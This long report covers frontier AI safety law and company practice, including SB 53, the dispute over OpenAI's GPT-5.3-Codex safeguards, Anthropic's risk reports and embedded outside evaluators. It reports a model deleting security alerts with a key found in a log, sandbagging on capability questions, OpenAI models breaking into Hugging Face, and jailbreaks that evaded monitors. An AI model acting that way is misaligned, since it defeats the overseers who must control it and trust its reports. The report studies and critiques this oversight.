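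The Carnegie report is closer to a defence of the law by people whose ideas shaped it than to an outside assessment. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and the Carnegie report, and Cuéllar helped lead the first and write the second. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI, and another of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The agreement between the two reports therefore adds little independent support for their advice, although these ties do not make the advice wrong. Wiener himself thought it too soon to judge the law in February 2026, when it had been in force for about a month.

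### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed California with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amendment the legislature had negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It takes effect in January 2027, as Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than SB 53's, but CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the Act, so outsiders would lack one of the main ways of learning about a hidden breach. The first version of the bill also required third-party evaluation. After fierce opposition, legislators reduced this to a duty to disclose whether a developer had used a third-party evaluator, as California had done, while Illinois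 made third-party evaluation compulsory.

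## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over a company's own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so one unclear sentence in a framework can decide whether the company has broken the law. On 5 February 2026, about five weeks after the Act took effect, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards this rating required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had not meant to require those safeguards for a model like this one.

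### What the framework required

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Such a model needs strict security controls, and safeguards against malicious users before release. It also needs "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The misalignment requirement covers use by OpenAI's own staff, so OpenAI could break it even if no customer had access.

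The two sides disagree about whether this requirement covers every model rated High or only those that also have "long-range autonomy". OpenAI defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. Four passages are relevant to the disagreement.

| Part of the framework | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
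| Safeguards for a High cyber rating | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | Midas |
| Risks from a High cyber rating | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks | OpenAI |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A model rated High in any tracked category needs a "misalignment" safeguards report | Midas, unless the passage covers only models that have the autonomy |
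| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy is one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that the risk is low enough | Midas |

OpenAI's reading is a plausible account of what the safeguards are for. The danger OpenAI describes is a model that gets around the company's controls, and a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to do so. Someone who wanted to focus safety effort where it mattered most might well have meant to exempt such a model.

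The appendix is hard to reconcile with this reading. It lists five claims OpenAI can make to show it has dealt with misalignment, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the requirement never applied to models without that capability, OpenAI would have no need to make that claim. In the framework's list of tracked risks, only the entry for a High cyber rating refers to this appendix, so OpenAI probably did not write the claim for some other risk. However, OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, which weakens the argument a little.

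*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was more certain, writing in February that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Midas has the better reading because it takes the requirement as written, while OpenAI's reading adds a condition. But the text is vague enough that OpenAI may have meant something else in good faith.

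The reading also affects how much OpenAI has to prove. If lack of autonomy is one way of meeting the requirement, OpenAI must support that claim with tests in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. If the requirement applies only to models that have autonomy, OpenAI can decide less formally that it has nothing to report.

### The safeguards OpenAI applied

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards against misuse in detail. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model warranted a High rating, but could not rule this out and so applied the rating as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, took action against suspicious accounts and required identity checks from people who often used the riskiest functions.

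OpenAI also published some unflattering results. In 1,375 hours of attempts, testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", each of which got past the monitor on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI still considered the remaining risk low enough, mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find and it could still catch the people who used them. Readers may well disagree, but they can use the published figures and reasoning to dispute that judgment.

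OpenAI wrote much less about misalignment. Its main safeguard was a system that monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. The monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, but OpenAI did not claim to have completed such a report. So if the requirement applied, OpenAI very probably had not met it, and outsiders know this only because the company disclosed it.

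The disclosure was easy to miss. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards" and mentioned no exception. The admission comes on page 29. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, compares the two passages in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In a note after the admission, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and that it had intended to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions. OpenAI published this interpretation with a model that would otherwise have broken the rule. Readers cannot tell whether this was the original meaning or an exception OpenAI made once it found that it could not comply. Drafts from April 2025, when OpenAI adopted the wording, might settle the question, but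 they are not public. Midas argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI's defence also depends on the factual claim that GPT‑5.3‑Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on tasks done by typing commands to a computer. In the framework it had published ten months earlier, OpenAI had named tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence that a model lacks this ability.

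The other results in the card are mixed. In OpenAI's favour, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a test suite from the security company Irregular. OpenAI's own simulated networks were also easier to attack than real targets because they lacked comparable defences and monitoring. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

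On the other side, the model passed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. US government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities. This makes a weak score somewhat less reassuring, although Apollo did not test for long-horizon autonomy.

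OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the ability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework, though none of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy.

Companies have an interest in how such judgements come out. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, has said its earlier rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable too, but the pressure is a good reason for someone outside the company to check it.

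### The official response

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The public record contains no official finding on the allegation or on which reading is right.

The question arose again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so the defence OpenAI used in February would be much harder to repeat. But the models were newer than GPT‑5.3‑Codex, so the incident is not evidence that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had the same ability. In September, OpenAI wrote that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions "applies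 to both internal development and external deployment".

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below the maximum under SB 53. No court has ruled yet, and the case could well end with a judgment on OpenAI's internal safeguards that doesn't decide what its framework means.

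### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Gallagher describes similar episodes at three other companies. Midas made these accusations itself, so its account is not neutral, but it includes replies from Google and xAI.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When Midas asked whether it had published any, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

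Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Midas took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible but unproven, because a developer can also raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer. Google's first answer did not address its own rule, which depends on how much performance improved. A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google may have kept its promise if it ran the further evaluations, but outsiders can't confirm that without seeing them and knowing which model they covered.

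xAI set a much clearer rule. In August 2025 it published a safety framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of dishonesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on a computer, as coding models do. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, likewise reported that the release violated the policy, citing company documents.

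SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release had no consequence under that law. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, Midas argued in July 2026 that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, may have broken California law by not publishing required transparency information. An allegation like that should be much easier to settle than the one about GPT‑5.3‑Codex, because anyone can check whether a company has published something.

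Midas does not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic presented the older policy as a voluntary statement of good practice that could go beyond what the law requires. In February 2026, the company dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards.

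A reasonable justification for keeping two documents is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises if every one became enforceable. OpenAI is in trouble partly because its framework was specific enough for Midas to point to a missing safeguard. But with two documents, the Attorney General can enforce only the weaker one, so a company could abandon its most important voluntary promise without breaking SB 53, provided it was honest about doing so.

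### How much the frameworks promise

In a 2025 study, SaferAI, whose researchers helped review DeepMind's safety case, measured how much these documents commit companies to. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

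The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 per cent. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unidentified risks.

The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI's limit on lying is the kind of precise commitment that should score well, yet within about a week xAI released a model that exceeded it. Even so, the gaps SaferAI found make breaches harder to recognise, because a company that never says how much risk is too much can defend almost any release.

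### Wording, evidence or the lack of an arbiter

Clearer wording would have helped most with GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Adding a clause about autonomy in April 2025 would have settled what the rule meant, but OpenAI would still have had no reliable way to test whether the model met the condition. Google's wording was also vague, but the bigger problem was that outsiders did not know which model they were using or what Google had tested. With Grok Code Fast 1, the limit was a number and the score was public, but xAI decided that its rule did not cover the model, and nobody had the authority to overrule the company.

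OpenAI has people who could challenge its interpretation, but all of them are inside the company. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Outside the company, the Attorney General can enforce SB 53 in court, but only after the fact. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

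An outside arbiter could have dealt with most of these disputes fairly quickly. It could have asked OpenAI for early drafts and evidence on autonomy, and asked Google which model Deep Think used. For xAI, it would have needed only the framework and the published score.

It could have done little about Anthropic's compliance framework. As Gallagher notes, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because the company wrote it to be easy to follow. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts under a federal regulator. The policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and prefers to let technologists lead. His objection is weaker against an expert body that can revise its rules often, but nobody has yet set one up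 for frontier AI.

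## Anthropic's risk reports and the evaluators companies invite in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is older and more ambitious than the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, remained voluntary. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, replacing its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short with a promise to publish regular risk assessments of its models and have outsiders review some of those assessments. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both gone further and invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

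### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops a commitment that had applied whatever other developers did. The policy's changelog gives the old commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic dropped it because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

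The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is large for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including malicious insiders, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises specific work, such as logging all critical development activity and systematically testing its models' behaviour, but it could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

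Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation the rewrite was meant for. Anthropic also decides which situation it is in, and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

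### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for improving its security and safeguards. Anthropic calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months and cover every model it has released and any internal model that adds significant risk. They must describe the threats, the evidence about each model and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from everyone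 else's, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

Unlike system cards, risk reports can also cover what happened after a release. In each one, Anthropic must say where its safeguards differed from the previous report's description, which roadmap goals it missed, and whether some of its earlier decisions to use a model internally still look reasonable. Pavlock and McCandless wanted similar reporting from public authorities.

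In effect, Anthropic has replaced a duty to stop with several duties to report. Some of these are easier to enforce through public criticism, since anyone can notice if six months pass without a risk report. Anthropic also promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. But this review doesn't cover whether the results were any good, so it could end up checking only paperwork, as the railway auditors did.

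### When outsiders must review a report

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if Anthropic has "significantly redacted" a risk report that covers a "highly capable" model. For now, a model is highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusion is right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

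If both conditions hold, the reviewer sees a version with almost nothing removed and has about 30 days to comment. The review must cover the quality of the evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer may publish criticism of Anthropic but not confidential information.

The first condition depends on the judgement that most needs checking. If Anthropic underestimates a model, it may wrongly conclude that the risk is low and that nobody outside has to review the report. The second condition covers redactions, so it may miss evidence that Anthropic never put in the report. In April, Anthropic (2026) reduced this problem by letting the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

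### Karnofsky's case against hard thresholds

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he takes "significant responsibility" for it. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The people making these assessments knew that finding the threshold had been crossed would be extremely expensive for their employer. Karnofsky described this pressure. If crossing a threshold no longer triggers a pause, assessors have less reason to avoid saying that a model has crossed it.

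Karnofsky also points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Many people nevertheless believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

Gallagher quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted this outcome in 2024. They expected companies to discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because their investors and computing providers would not tolerate expensive restraint. Gallagher agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, but she proposes an independent standard-setter rather than a looser policy.

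The critics have the stronger argument. If commercial pressure distorts a company's judgement about its own thresholds, the natural remedy is for someone else to make that judgement. Removing the thresholds leaves the same people judging the risk, with fewer rules to hold them to. Anthropic partly agrees, and writes in its new policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. Karnofsky's strongest reply is that no third party had that authority in February 2026, and that a promise a company will abandon under pressure may be worse than none because people rely on it.

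### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. One section dealt with automated research, which could be dangerous if it made weapons or AI advance too quickly for anyone to manage. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

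According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for research in other fields. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so full automation was some way off. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for those tests to rule much out, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

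Anthropic gave METR a non-public document with details of the survey, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR also used material from an earlier review of another Anthropic report, including five passages redacted from the public version. The two organisations discussed the evidence in a shared chat channel.

METR found most of its problems in the survey:

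- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option for whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- **The framing favoured one result.** The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was considering, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **Only some people had to explain themselves.** Five employees first gave an answer other than the lowest one, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.
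- **Employees may be poor judges.** METR's own experiments had made it sceptical that people can accurately estimate how much AI affects their work.

The first problem is probably the worst. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance would be no basis for calling the risk very low.

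METR also objected that full automation is the wrong test, because AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's argument did not cover this case. Anthropic also had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

The survey also offers some support for Karnofsky's worry about pressure. Anthropic ran it under the old policy and told employees it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. After the follow-ups, Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their answers, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

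METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests, other information from Anthropic, and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had that last evidence when it released the model in February, so METR's agreement supports the conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

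### What changed and who controlled the text

METR (2026) published two versions of the review on 8 May. The original assessed the report as Anthropic had issued it. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections METR expected, disclosing the missing survey answer and stating that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR recommended reading the original, which records the miscount.

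These corrections changed the wording. The updated version did not resolve METR's objections to the argument itself, and no rule required Anthropic to answer them. METR rated several of the problems "significant" but none "critical", a label it reserved for problems that would make it disagree with the conclusion. It said that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information.

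The February report contained no marked redactions for METR to judge, although it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. No outsider, including METR, assessed whether Anthropic should have published that evidence, which was one of the most important questions about the report. Anthropic could also have redacted sensitive information from METR's review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither. The veto was still a serious weakness, because a company could use it to suppress the most critical reviews and let the public see only the milder ones. METR said it wanted to get rid of such vetoes.

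Anthropic's next widely discussed risk report came in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes some of the report's candid disclosures, including the missing filters. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It published a review of the report by one of its own models, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review may help Anthropic find mistakes, but it is not independent verification because Anthropic controls the model.

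In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review. He also thought Anthropic conceded several objections in its risk report without changing its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more continuous scrutiny. He wanted AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them to confirm that they had. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic roughly the access its own risk teams have, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow.

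Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR could publish without prior approval, so Anthropic no longer had the veto it held over METR's review in the spring. Anthropic could still make limited redactions, covering matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR could say what kind of material Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

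Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those on the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Readers told that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic model therefore need to know the evaluators' tier.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank inspectors work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

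Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that auditors can have close access and stay independent. He told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they should be criticising. Yet he also thinks that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. It is difficult to meet both needs, though a company could at least rotate the evaluators and let them work under their own managers. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

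Her concern soon looked justified. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

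This is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But for this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", far more than the limited categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have come under a different agreement, but the public still got much less than the October announcement suggested.

METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to read it. Readers could see how much the conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but could not judge whether METR had interpreted that evidence well. Cotra's objection to verdicts without evidence therefore applies here, even though METR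 had excellent access and was open about the gaps.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within three weeks of making its pledge, at about the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Some of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which METR and another research group had examined in the summer. The researchers and OpenAI give sharply different accounts of why they were dismissed.

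Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

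Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the stated reason a pretext and feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR. Wang warned that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

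OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to outside assessors. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

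The two accounts overlap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. So contact with outsiders was apparently part of the reason, and the dispute is about whether the researchers exceeded what OpenAI had authorised. The public can't settle this, but an investigator with access to the researchers' messages and OpenAI's rules probably could.

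The case also shows a weakness in inviting evaluators. Employees can explain what a document leaves out, but they will talk freely only if they know what they may say. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This encouragement gives staff some protection if a dispute arises later. SB 53 would add little protection, because its whistleblower provisions do not cover conversations with METR.

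### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI maintained its relationship with METR, announcing agreements with it and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement in which AI companies promised independent assessments.

The tasks in the table come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and most of the limits come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article quotes the terms directly.

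| Assessor | Task | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examine whether models might work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months inside OpenAI, which chooses the staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to models and systems; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |
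| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Access as agreed with OpenAI, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

OpenAI said that assessors would receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models "based on what each evaluation needs". This is much more access than outside testers usually get, but much less than employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with Altman's promise of "employee level" access.

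Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news would have good reason to stay silent, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements about things they learn informally. It also said no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

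Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. But he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge. He is right, judging by the terms OpenAI has agreed so far. If Altman had specified in September how many evaluators would have access to which systems, and by what date, OpenAI would have found it much harder to present a smaller programme as progress towards the same goal.

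An assessor with a narrow question and full access to the relevant data may reach a firmer conclusion than six people examining a whole company. But OpenAI agreed to the scope of each assessment, so a good result on the four chosen questions would reveal little about the questions left out. Each assessor should therefore publish what it asked to examine and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI also has some control over when the public learns of a problem. In September it set out seven principles for assessors, one of which was that a company should have time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI released a model on weak evidence, because publishing that finding would not increase the danger.

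### Money and staff

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue, reputation and success should not "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with it. Because of the word "entirely", an evaluator that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI companies might still qualify. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is stricter and says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess.

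The organisations differ in how exposed they are to commercial pressure. METR, SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofits, and METR asks the public for donations. Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged, is a large consulting business that gets its revenue from corporate clients. Goodfire is partly a supplier, because it is using its product to help OpenAI find and correct faults in its models. A supplier is badly placed to tell the public that its customer should not have released a model, though Goodfire's work may well improve safety.

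Being funded by donations does not make an evaluator fully independent either. METR's influence comes largely from its access to information that others cannot see, and each company decides whether to renew that access. Even an evaluator that has never received a fee could lose access after a harsh report. A company could reduce this problem by committing to provide access for a fixed term of several years and to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

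The teams are also very small for the task. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Six METR employees cannot come close to covering every role at a company of Anthropic's size. The three outside researchers who examined OpenAI's records in the summer had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often wrong or overconfident. Hiring more people would help, but only if funders pay for them, since fees from the developers would bring back the original conflict of interest.

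Even a large, well-funded evaluator could not force a company to act. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that outside testing also needs agreed standards of measurement, a way to alert others to failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The METR reviews show why a duty to fix problems matters. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about risk, and Anthropic's policy did not require it to produce a better argument before releasing its next model.

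## The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's account of it

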